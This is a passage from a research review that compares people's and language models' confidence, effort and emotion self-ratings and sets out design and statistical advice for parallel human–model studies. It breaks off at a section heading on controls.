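Results can depend on the method as well as on the task and the model. Liu and colleagues note that evaluations of the same kind can disagree because they use different rating scales or get confidence from token probabilities instead of a model's words. The table therefore covers only stated confidence, and leaves out forecasting scores because they don't isolate it.

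| Question | Result so far | Stable or variable |
|---|---|---|
| Are models overconfident on average? | Usually, but Cash and colleagues found underconfidence in Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Kim and colleagues found almost none in the best July 2026 models | Common, but depends on the model |
| Are people overconfident on average? | On the Oscars, Pictionary and university questions, but not on football, trivia estimates made afterwards, or facts about Japan | Depends on the task |
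| Does overconfidence grow as questions get harder? | Yes in published human data and in the models that Michael and colleagues tested, though less in reasoning models | Fairly stable direction, variable size |
| Do ratings separate right answers from errors? | Well in Pictionary for people and models, barely on the university questions for either | Depends on the task |
| Who separates them better? | Similar in Pictionary at equal accuracy, but experts did far better than models in the study by Sehwag and colleagues | Depends on the task and model |
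| Do estimates improve after answering? | People's did in Pictionary, ChatGPT's and Gemini's got worse, and Claude Haiku's improved on factual questions | Depends on the task and model |
| Are people and models sure about the same questions? | Strongly for people and ChatGPT in Pictionary, weakly on general trivia | Depends on the task |

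## Effort, ability and emotion ratings from models

Most studies that gave people and models the same questions asked only for confidence. The fullest data on models' other self-ratings come from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who found that effort ratings usually predicted a model's errors better than confidence ratings did. Hoch and colleagues had found the reverse in people. The two studies differed so much that their opposite results may have little to do with whether people or models gave the ratings.

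### How the models rated themselves

Each prompt contained a question and asked for an answer, a description of what the model felt while solving it, and seven ratings from 1 to 10. The model gave all of this in one reply, always rating its confidence last. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't define terms such as "self-esteem", because they wanted the models' default responses.

The 38 tasks covered eight domains, including coding, maths, science and understanding people. Each domain had about 400 standard questions from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests for language models, and about 400 hard ones from newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Three of the 12 models were proprietary: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other nine were open models, which anyone can download.

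### How much better than confidence

For each model, the researchers found which of the seven ratings best separated right answers from wrong ones. This was usually effort or ability. On the standard tasks, that rating's AUROC2 was on average 10.1 percentage points higher than confidence's in proprietary models and 8.4 points higher in open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points, respectively.

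These figures overstate the advantage, because confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best of the seven, picked afterwards, can never do worse than confidence. Comparing effort alone with confidence alone is fairer. The paper's breakdown by type of task implies that effort led by about 3 to 5 points on average. But for GPT-5.2 mini, confidence led by 2 to 5 points. Effort had its largest lead, 9 to 15 points, in a version of Qwen3-30B whose confidence ratings carried almost no information about its errors.

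Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether the other ratings add anything to confidence. They used a statistical model to predict whether each answer was right from its confidence rating, then added another rating and measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the ratings / log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood measures how well the predictions fit the actual results. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the ratings predict success no better than the overall success rate does, and 0.2 is already a very good fit. Adding effort raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. The gains for proprietary models were below 0.05 on standard tasks, but adding ability raised Claude's pseudo-R² by 0.115 on hard ones. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals each added almost nothing.

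Adding all the other ratings at once raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.17. But averaging the seven ratings gave an AUROC2 7 to 12 points worse, on average, than confidence alone. Methods that learned from the data how to combine the ratings did better than confidence, by up to 17 points for open models on hard tasks, but they need questions with known answers.

More elaborate ways of asking for confidence also helped. When GPT-5.2 mini broke a task into steps and rated its confidence in each, or gave four possible answers and rated each one, its AUROC2 was 0.88 or 0.89. A plain ability rating did as well, at 0.89. For the two open models in this test, a plain effort rating did better than every method of asking for confidence.

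### Hard tasks and hard questions

Most of these results combine questions from many tasks, so a rating can score well just because it differs between hard and easy tasks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about chemical elements and 10 of 100 expert maths questions, and rates its effort as 2 on every chemistry question and 8 on every maths question. AUROC2 is 0.5 within each task, because identical ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones, but 0.90 when the two tasks are combined.

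The ratings probably separated right from wrong answers partly because some tasks were harder than others. Effort had an average AUROC2 of 0.75 across tasks with one objectively correct answer. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues analysed each task separately, even the best of the seven ratings averaged only about 0.65 to 0.68 on such tasks. They also found that the competence ratings separated right from wrong answers better in domains where accuracy varied more between tasks.

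Distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones is still useful, because someone who sends a chatbot a mixture of requests wants to know which kinds it is likely to fail. But this ability is weaker evidence of self-monitoring, since an observer could make the same distinction by reading the questions.

### Retrieval and reasoning

To see whether the best rating depends on the task, the researchers had three other language models sort the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Confidence and ability ratings did best on tasks that require recalling a fact, and effort ratings did best on most tasks that require reasoning. The table shows AUROC2 with all 12 models' answers combined.

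| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.83 | 0.68 | Ability, 0.86 |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.64 | 0.70 | Effort, 0.70 |
| Procedures, such as coding and maths | 0.68 | 0.77 | Effort, 0.77 |
| Fast, intuitive thinking | 0.70 | 0.67 | Ability, 0.72 |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.64 | 0.72 | Effort, 0.72 |

The authors find this intuitive, since a model can recall a fact correctly or incorrectly without much effort. However, the factual category contains only four tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. The models got 93% right on one set of questions about chemical elements, while GPT, Claude and DeepSeek each got about 22% right on a test of obscure facts. The figures for confidence and ability may be high partly because these ratings separate the easy tasks from the hard ones.

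### Calibration without probabilities

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort was better calibrated than confidence. To measure calibration, they rescaled each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1, reversed the effort scale, and treated the result as the probability of being right. For example, if a model's effort ratings run from 1 to 10, an effort of 4 becomes a 67% chance of being right.

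| Average estimate minus accuracy, 12 models | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 0 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| Hard tasks | 13 points | 39 points | 42 points |

The conversion is arbitrary, because an effort rating of 4 doesn't imply a 67% chance of success. Ratings near the middle of the scale will also look well calibrated on tasks where a model gets about half the answers right. The paper gives this as the reason for the low calibration errors of pleasantness and self-esteem, and it could also explain part of effort's advantage.

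Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between rating levels, doesn't depend on this conversion. Effort ratings had higher resolution than confidence ratings in all 12 models on the hard tasks and in 10 of 12 on the standard ones. This is better evidence that effort ratings are informative, although separating hard tasks from easy ones again raises their score.

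### What the ratings reflect

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran several checks on whether the ratings meant anything. One was a factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and two of the larger open models, the competence ratings formed one group and the ratings of feeling another. In several other open models, all seven ratings formed a single group. In the smallest models, effort ratings didn't even move in the opposite direction to ability ratings. The analysis makes it unlikely that the larger models' ratings are random, but it can't show that they come from self-monitoring, because a model could learn from ordinary text that people who feel able also tend to feel confident.

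In another check, four models rated themselves with phrases such as "to a large extent" instead of numbers. Agreement with the original ratings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 to 0.95 for the competence ratings, but only 0.55 to 0.61 for self-esteem. Agreement was also high when the models gave one rating at a time, at 0.91 to 0.94 for effort. So the competence ratings don't depend much on the numerical scale or on the model having just given six other ratings.

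Larger models tended to give lower effort ratings, so these ratings don't depend only on the question. The rank correlation between size and effort was −0.45 on standard tasks and −0.25 on hard ones. But self-esteem ratings correlated even more strongly with size (−0.54 on standard tasks), and it is hard to see why a more capable model should have lower self-esteem. Differences in how models use the scales could therefore explain some of the effort result.

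Length alone can't explain the models' effort ratings. The ratings rose only weakly with the length of the question (a correlation of 0.29 on standard tasks), and they still predicted correctness in all 12 models after the researchers controlled for the length of the question and the response.

The most demanding check controlled for question difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rated how hard each question would be for a language model and for a college graduate. The researchers then measured how much each self-rating added beyond these outside ratings. The table shows the average gain in pseudo-R² across the 12 models.

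| Tasks and control | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, controlling for length | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Standard, controlling for difficulty | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Hard, controlling for length | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Hard, controlling for difficulty | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The authors conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value. Most of the effects did remain statistically significant on the standard tasks, but they were about 83% to 93% smaller than with the control for length. Effort also lost its lead once difficulty was taken into account. Confidence then added slightly more than effort on both sets of tasks, and on the hard tasks effort was significant in only six models.

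Controlling for difficulty may remove some real self-knowledge, since when a model detects that it is struggling, the question is often hard for everyone. The difficulty ratings also came from a single outside model, which may have misjudged some questions. Even so, the result suggests that effort ratings have an advantage mostly because they track difficulty. The models also agreed much more closely on which tasks took the most effort than on which deserved the most confidence.

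### Deciding whether to answer

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether rating effort helps a model decide which questions to skip. Six models answered hard questions under six conditions. Depending on the condition, they had to answer every question, could skip questions freely, or could skip them after rating their confidence, effort, ability or all three. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

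| Model | Must answer | May skip | After confidence | After effort | After ability | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
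| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.3 |

Rating effort helped more than rating confidence in five of the six models, but the difference was large only for Claude. Part of Claude's improvement came from skipping more of the hardest test, expert maths, where it skipped 67% of the questions after rating its effort and 36% after rating its confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered after rating effort was 3.1%, compared with 4.1% when it had to answer every question. Claude's effort ratings correctly reflected that expert maths was hard for it, but they did not identify which questions it could answer.

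Claude did much better on obscure facts when it didn't have to answer every question. It got 22% right when it had to answer them all. When it rated its confidence first, 44% of the answers it gave were correct, and when it rated its effort first, 50% were correct.

The evidence for effort from ratings given before answering is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers ranked the questions by each rating and checked whether the models did better on those ranked as most promising. Confidence gave a better ranking than effort in four of the six models, so effort's lead in the main experiment, where models rated themselves after answering, may not extend to predictions.

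### Why the human result can't yet be compared

Hoch and colleagues found an average gamma between ratings and correctness of 0.41 for confidence and −0.18 for invested effort. The models' results seem to reverse this order, but several differences between the studies could explain the reversal.

Hoch and colleagues calculated gamma separately for each task, so it didn't reflect whether people's effort ratings tracked differences in difficulty between tasks. The measure used for the models' effort ratings did reflect this, which may account for much of those ratings' advantage. The proper comparison is between effort and confidence within each task.

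AUROC2 and gamma also treat ties differently. The models gave the top confidence rating 37% of the time but the lowest effort rating only 6%. The ties in confidence pull its AUROC2 towards 0.5, but similar ties wouldn't have lowered people's gamma.

Scoring errors may also have affected the models' results. The researchers marked most answers correct only if they exactly matched the listed answer. Claude got only 1 of 43 moral comparisons right by this method, although each had only two possible answers and guessing should have gotten about 20 right. This suggests that the scoring program rejected correct answers because they were in the wrong format.

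The wording is a smaller problem, since the models' main effort question was close to the one about invested effort. But each person gave only one kind of rating, while the models gave seven. In the skipping experiment, the models instead rated how much effort they would "need to expend". This is closer to required effort, which is a somewhat better predictor of errors in people.

The reversal also doesn't hold for GPT-5.2 mini, where confidence was the better predictor, as it is in people. If other strong models show the same pattern, the contrast may be between weak and strong models rather than between models and people.

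### Reasoning length and response time

Researchers can also compare effort without ratings, by measuring how long people take to answer and how many tokens a model writes while reasoning. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted people's response times, both across problems within a task and across types of task.

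The published study used seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The most demanding type for both was the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. De Varda counted tokens instead of timing the models because response times depend on the hardware.

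One possible explanation is that longer questions take people longer to read and also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems that involve finding the most plausible explanation. Problem length correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67), but response times and reasoning tokens were still associated after controlling for length.

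The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts on 50 made-up words and found no consistent relationship, though one model showed some positive results. The models and people may have relied on different features of the words, or the task may have involved too little reasoning for token counts to measure.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much it may write, did not change how closely its token counts matched people's response times. The paper also notes that token counts are a rough measure because they don't reflect differences in how much processing each token needs.

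Critics of de Varda and colleagues have asked whether the written reasoning is real work or only looks like it. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the text can reflect how demanding a problem is even if the text isn't a faithful record of the model's thinking.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that models write more on problems they get wrong, while people spend less time on theirs. If effort ratings follow time spent and tokens written, a high rating should be a better sign of an error in models than in people. This is the best reason to think that part of the reversed ranking is real. But the pattern in people depends on the task, since the people Hoch and colleagues tested reported slightly more effort on their errors.

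It isn't clear that models' effort ratings rise with the number of tokens they use. In people, Hoch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between invested effort and time. In models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.14 between effort and response length. But many of their tasks needed only a short answer, such as a choice among several options, so response length may be a poor measure of the work involved. A better test would compare effort ratings with the number of reasoning tokens on each question.

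### Ratings of emotional situations

Researchers have compared people's and models' appraisals directly, but mostly for emotional situations. In these studies, a rater might read about someone who has lost a job and judge how unpleasant the situation is or who is to blame. The model isn't rating its own performance, and it can do well by knowing how people usually describe such events. Agreement with people therefore shows that a model uses words such as "effort" and "pleasant" roughly as people do. A model must do this for its self-ratings to be meaningful, but they can still be inaccurate.

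*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) collected ratings of 241 Reddit posts on 24 appraisal dimensions, with a written reason for each rating. The best models predicted these ratings well, but open models did not. The gap may have narrowed, because open models have improved greatly since then.

Agreement also depends on whose point of view the model takes. Ala Tak and Jonathan Gratch found in 2024 that GPT-4 matched people's judgments of how someone else would appraise a situation better than it matched people's reports about themselves. In 2025, Tak, Gratch and Klaus Scherer found that models reproduced the links between appraisals and emotions that theory predicts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that models' ratings usually change when the models take on different personalities, but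 that the ratings don't reflect differences between cultures.

Some dimensions are harder for models than others. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), every model linked particular emotions to whether an event helped or hindered a person's goals. The models did worse on accountability, meaning who was responsible for the event. Llama 3's accountability ratings didn't differ significantly between emotions, although responsibility is one of the main differences between anger and guilt.

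*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) comes closest to using the same method for people and models. Seventy-two Americans and eight models rated 270 everyday situations on 17 dimensions, including effort and pleasantness. Each question named an emotion and asked the rater to imagine feeling it in the situation. People and models got the same wording, and several people rated each situation.

The models' ratings arranged the emotions in broadly the same way as people's did, but varied much less within each emotion. When the researchers trained a program to identify which of the 15 emotions a set of ratings described, it scored 0.26 on people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 on the models', where 1 is perfect. The models also agreed with one another about each emotion more closely than different groups of people did.

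Noise could explain part of this difference, because each situation had fewer than four human ratings on average and the raters agreed only modestly. The authors report that the result held after they controlled for this. People also differed from one another in consistent ways, with a correlation of 0.66 between their rating habits in two halves of the situations. Comparing a model only with the average person would hide these differences.

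Removing the name of the emotion from the question made the models' ratings more varied, but they still varied less than people's. Asking the models to rate someone else's situation made their ratings less varied. It also led them to rate the same negative situations as less unpleasant and less effortful.

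## How to design a parallel study

People and language models usually differ in accuracy on the same questions, and most measures of how well ratings separate right answers from errors change with accuracy. Researchers can make accuracy equal by giving people and models different questions, but then they can't check whether both are sure about the same ones. A parallel study therefore needs a core set of questions that both groups answer, plus further sets with difficulty adjusted to each person and model.

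### Identical questions or equal accuracy

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models French general-knowledge questions that 181 people had answered in an earlier study. The models got 66% right and the people 72%. AUROC2 was 0.57 for the models and 0.71 for the people. The accuracy gap may explain part of the difference in AUROC2, but probably not most of it. With the strongest current models and ordinary trivia, the accuracy gap would be much larger and would favour the models.

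Asking people and models identical questions can also be unfair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows psychology's distinction between what a creature knows and what it shows in a particular test. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they do know something about gravity. Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each its own version of the task.

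One of his examples shows why people and models may each need their own version of a task. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. One study, which chose its patches by testing people, found that the accuracy of image-recognition programs declined gradually instead. This looked like a basic difference in how people and programs see. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a program, its accuracy collapsed too.

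The table shows which part of a parallel study suits which question.

| Question | Part of the study |
|---|---|
| Are people and models sure about the same questions? | Shared core |
| How well calibrated is each on the same material? | Shared core |
| Do ratings predict the rater's own success better than an observer's ratings do? | Shared core |
| At equal accuracy, do ratings separate right answers from errors equally well? | Adjusted sets |
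| At equal accuracy, is either group more overconfident? | Adjusted sets |
| Does effort predict errors better than confidence does? | Adjusted sets, one task at a time |

It is safer to adjust difficulty by generating questions from a rule than by searching a quiz for questions that a strong model gets wrong. Such a search will mostly find misleading questions, along with some that the model missed by bad luck. A program can instead generate questions about which of two randomly chosen towns has more inhabitants, which get harder as the populations get closer. It can also generate puzzles about the order of people in a queue, which get harder with every extra clue that the solver has to combine.

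With adjusted sets, a difference in AUROC2 could come from the questions. A question comparing two towns of nearly equal size, for example, may offer fewer clues about whether an answer is right. Researchers can check this by including a few smaller models that score about as well as people on the core. These models answer the same questions as people with about the same accuracy, but the result may not hold for stronger models.

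### New questions and answer format

Models may have seen published questions and their answers during training. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 50 models 258 published psychology experiments, checked for this by showing models the materials and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 titles exactly, and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. How well a model recalled titles was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's.

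That result is only partly reassuring for a study of confidence, because a model could have memorized an answer without memorizing the title of the paper it came from, and this would change both the model's accuracy and its confidence. Generated questions mostly avoid the problem. The towns' populations are in the training text, but the particular comparison probably isn't, and people are in a similar position because they have heard of some of the towns. The puzzles can use random names, so they are new to both people and models.

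Two-option questions are best for the main tasks, because they let researchers calculate M-ratio and avoid errors in scoring typed answers. Models may favour an option because of its position, so Hou and colleagues gave them each question in both orders. People would remember the question the second time, so the fair equivalent is to give each order to half the people and both orders to every model, in separate conversations.

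### Instructions and practice

*CogGym* offers a practical way to give people and models the same materials. Researchers describe an experiment in one file, and software turns it into a web page for people and a prompt for models. They then compare the result with the original experiment and correct any differences. The whole conversion takes about an hour. The format doesn't yet support tasks in which the next question depends on earlier answers. To adjust the difficulty, researchers could prepare a separate list of questions for each level and assign one after the practice questions.

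*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. But identical instructions don't guarantee that both do the same task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tested models on a memory task that asked whether the current letter matched the one a set number of steps back. Even with detailed instructions and demonstrations, weak models made errors consistent with using a different number of steps. Some stronger models started with the right task but drifted to another as their errors accumulated.

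A study should include some very easy questions, spread throughout, and exclude any person or model that fails too many of them. Researchers must use the same exclusion rule for people and models, and set it before they see the results. They should also count refusals and unusable answers instead of asking again until they get a usable one.

### Time and tools

In a study of self-ratings, neither people nor models should have outside tools, because a confidence rating given after a web search is partly a rating of the search results. Earlier studies differ widely in what they let people use. *AwarenessBench* (2026) allowed its 36 participants pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let 424 people use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI. That can be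 sensible for measuring what people achieve at work.

People should have pen and paper when they are compared with a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the model can look back at its notes. If the model must answer at once, it is better to compare it with people who work in their heads.

A time limit in seconds has no useful equivalent for models. Researchers could limit tokens instead, but nobody knows how many tokens equal 30 seconds of human thought. The adjusted sets reduce this problem because they equalise accuracy whatever resources each side uses. The time limit is still useful for people because it makes it harder to consult a chatbot. A parallel study should state what resources people had and how their test differed from the model's, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to do.

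### Feedback and memory of earlier questions

Feedback during the test would help people more than models. Someone who learns that they got seven of the last ten questions wrong will lower their confidence, but a model that gets each question in a new conversation can't. The simplest solution is to give no feedback to either.

People remember earlier questions even without feedback. Researchers could give a model a similar history by asking all the questions in one conversation, but its access to the earlier questions would be much better than a person's memory of them. When Hou and colleagues gave models a written word list that stayed in view, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, while people who had heard the list in the original task recalled 7.2.

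A long conversation can also change a model's ratings. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found that models' self-descriptions became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the models answered more items of a personality questionnaire.

A study should ask the model each question in a new conversation and also ask all the questions in one long conversation, because neither arrangement is identical to what people experience. New conversations are better for the main results because the answers don't affect one another. If the results are similar in the long conversation, memory of earlier questions probably doesn't explain the difference between people and models. For people, researchers can randomise the order of questions and check whether the ratings drift over the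 session.

### The rating scale

Dai and Wang found that on a scale from 0 to 100, the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers. The ratings were more informative on a scale from 0 to 20. A question such as "How many chances in 20 are there that your answer is right?" would keep that scale and make each number a probability. The instructions should tell both people and models to rate a pure guess between two options as 10.

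Cash and colleagues used a scale from 50% to 100% for their two-option football predictions. This suits people, who should not be less than 50% sure of the option they picked. But it is risky for models, whose ratings barely moved when Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale. A scale from 0% to 100% also lets raters show that they noticed a mistake after answering.

A model's choice between labelled options can depend more on the labels than on what they stand for. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. One of these, Gemma3 27B, got 87% of the answers right but always bet one sweet. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time under both labellings. A study that uses labelled options instead of numbers therefore has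 to swap the labels.

### The order of ratings and the wording of effort

When a model gives several ratings in one reply, it predicts each rating partly from the ones before it. People can also try to make their ratings consistent, though they may have felt sure or unsure before they saw any scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues always asked for confidence last, so the other ratings could have influenced it. A parallel study should randomise the order for both people and models. It can also collect each rating alone from some people and in some model conversations, to test whether the other ratings affect it.

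Researchers should ask separately how much effort a task required and how much effort the participant chose to put in, since the two can relate to people's performance in opposite ways. Half the people can get each question, so that no one has to answer two that look almost the same. Each model can answer both, in separate conversations.

The effort question may refer to different things for people and models, even when the wording is identical. People can report a feeling of strain, but it is unknown whether models have anything similar, and a model's rating could instead reflect what people usually write about such questions. Rewording the question cannot solve this, so the study also needs a separate measure of effort.

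### Recruitment and incentives

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Experts or students may have better insight into their own answers than most people, so researchers shouldn't generalize from them to the wider population. Collecting data from ordinary people also helps prevent what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

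Offering people and language models the same money makes little sense. Firestone notes that researchers who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because the same reward would mean different things to each.

Researchers can base people's bonuses on the Brier score, which rewards honest confidence ratings. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right. If they state 70%, their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they state 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Researchers can give models the same explanation of the scoring rule, and testing them without it as well would show whether the explanation changes their ratings. Researchers can't pay a bonus for accurate effort ratings in this way, because those ratings have no answer key.

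### Repeated runs are not people

Two hundred runs of one model may not be comparable to responses from 200 people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, describes studies that treat one model's answers to varied prompts as a population. But Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, point out that nobody knows whether a model is more like a population or like one average person. They note that this matters because no questionnaire can be validated on a single individual.

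Data from repeated runs of a model look very different from data from people. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 answers to two personality questionnaires from each of three models, varying the randomness settings. One model gave the same answer to some items every time, so they couldn't analyse its data as planned. In the football study, Cash and colleagues treated ChatGPT's nine weekly runs as nine participants. Its estimates of its own success rate had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 17.0 for people. Because all nine runs came from one chatbot, they can show how it does in different weeks but can't be used to estimate how much chatbots differ.

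The value of repeated runs depends on how similar their answers are:

effective number of answers = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same question. If ρ is 0.9, then 87 runs are equivalent to 87 / 78.4 = 1.1 independent answers to that question, and more runs would barely help.

Researchers need many questions to support a claim about one named model, but many models to support a claim about language models in general. Those models should preferably come from different families, because versions of the same model tend to be alike. Hou and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated uncertainty. In their nine largest models, which came from six families, AUROC2 was only 0.03 below the human figure. The 95% interval ran from 0.14 below to 0.10 above, so there were too few models and families to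 show whether the gap had closed.

A mixed model, a type of regression for grouped data, can account for people, models and questions at once. For agent i (a person or a model), question j and run k:

log-odds of being right = β₀ + β₁Cᵢⱼₖ + β₂Gᵢ + β₃CᵢⱼₖGᵢ + aᵢ + bᵢCᵢⱼₖ + uⱼ + dⱼGᵢ + vᵢⱼ

C is the confidence rating, measured in standard deviations from the agent's own average, so that agents who use the scale differently are easier to compare. G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The four β values are the same for all agents, and β₃ is the one of interest. If β₃ is negative, confidence is less strongly associated with being right in models than in people.

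The other terms are random effects, which allow for differences between individual agents and questions:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aᵢ | How much better or worse this agent is than its group |
| bᵢ | How much more or less informative this agent's confidence is |
| uⱼ | How easy this question is for people |
| dⱼ | How much easier or harder it is for models than for people |
| vᵢⱼ | What a model's repeated answers to the same question have in common (models only) |

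A parallel study should estimate the spread of aᵢ and bᵢ separately for people and models, because models may differ from one another much more or much less than people do.

Leaving out bᵢ can produce many false positives. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*, built 5,000 artificial experiments from real confidence data. In each, they drew two groups from the same people, so there was no true difference between the groups. A mixed model without bᵢ showed a significant difference in 29.5% of the experiments, when the rate should have been 5%. With bᵢ, the rate was 4.7%. False positives became more common as the number of trials rose, so leaving out bᵢ would be especially harmful in studies of language models, which can answer thousands of questions.

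Calculating AUROC2 for each agent and comparing the two groups with an ordinary t-test also had a false positive rate of 4.7%. This method is easier to explain and doesn't depend on the form of the equation, so it is a good main analysis for the adjusted sets. The mixed model is more useful for the core, where everyone answers the same questions and a few unusual ones could affect a whole group.

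### Whether a scale means the same to both groups

An effort rating of 7 from a person and a 7 from a model may not mean the same thing. Psychologists face this problem when they compare people from different cultures, and they call the property they need measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a standard equation:

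X = α + λξ + ε

In the model X = α + λξ + ε, X is the rating and ξ is the hidden quantity it is meant to measure, such as how demanding a question was. The intercept α is the average rating when ξ is zero, the loading λ is how much the rating rises per unit of ξ, and ε is noise. A scale is fully invariant if people and models have the same distribution of ratings at any given value of ξ. Researchers can also test weaker forms of invariance. If only λ is the same for both groups, researchers can compare how much ratings change between questions but not the average ratings.

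Suppose people's effort ratings follow 2 + 1.0 × ξ and a model's follow 2 + 0.5 × ξ, where ξ is the question's demand. A question with a demand of 6 gets an 8 from people and a 5 from the model. Someone who compared the average ratings would conclude that the question was easier for the model, although it was equally demanding for both.

Similar average scores are weak evidence that a model responds as people do. Sühr and colleagues note that people's average scores on personality questionnaires are often near the middle of the scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle, because some items are worded in the opposite direction and scored in reverse.

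Confidence is the easiest scale to check, because researchers can compare each rating with the proportion of right answers. If people are right 80% of the time when they say 16 in 20, but models are right only 65% of the time when they say it, the same rating means different things to a listener. For effort, the best available check is to vary the puzzles' difficulty and see whether ratings rise with each added clue in both groups. Equal increases would be some evidence of equal loadings, but only if each clue adds as much difficulty for models as for people, which may not be true.

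Researchers often test invariance with factor analysis. This can mislead them, because ratings can be related one way across the questions a single agent answers and the opposite way across agents. The following ratings are invented.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, effort | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Person A, ability | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Person B, effort | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Person B, ability | 10 | 8 | 9 |

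If each person's ability ratings fall as their effort ratings rise, but some people use higher numbers for everything, then people with higher average effort ratings can also have higher average ability ratings. Factor analysis of one agent's ratings on many questions would then put effort and ability at opposite ends of a factor, while factor analysis of many people's averages would put them at the same end.

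Bhattacharyya and colleagues analysed each model's ratings across questions. The proper human comparison is people's ratings across the same questions, after subtracting each person's average. Studies of how traits vary between people should instead be compared with studies of how traits vary between models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) is a study of this second kind, with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to either kind of human data. When Peereboom and colleagues tried to fit the standard personality factors to runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 and the other never reached a solution.

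A factor analysis can also fail when simpler checks look fine. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a test in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable.

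### Controls

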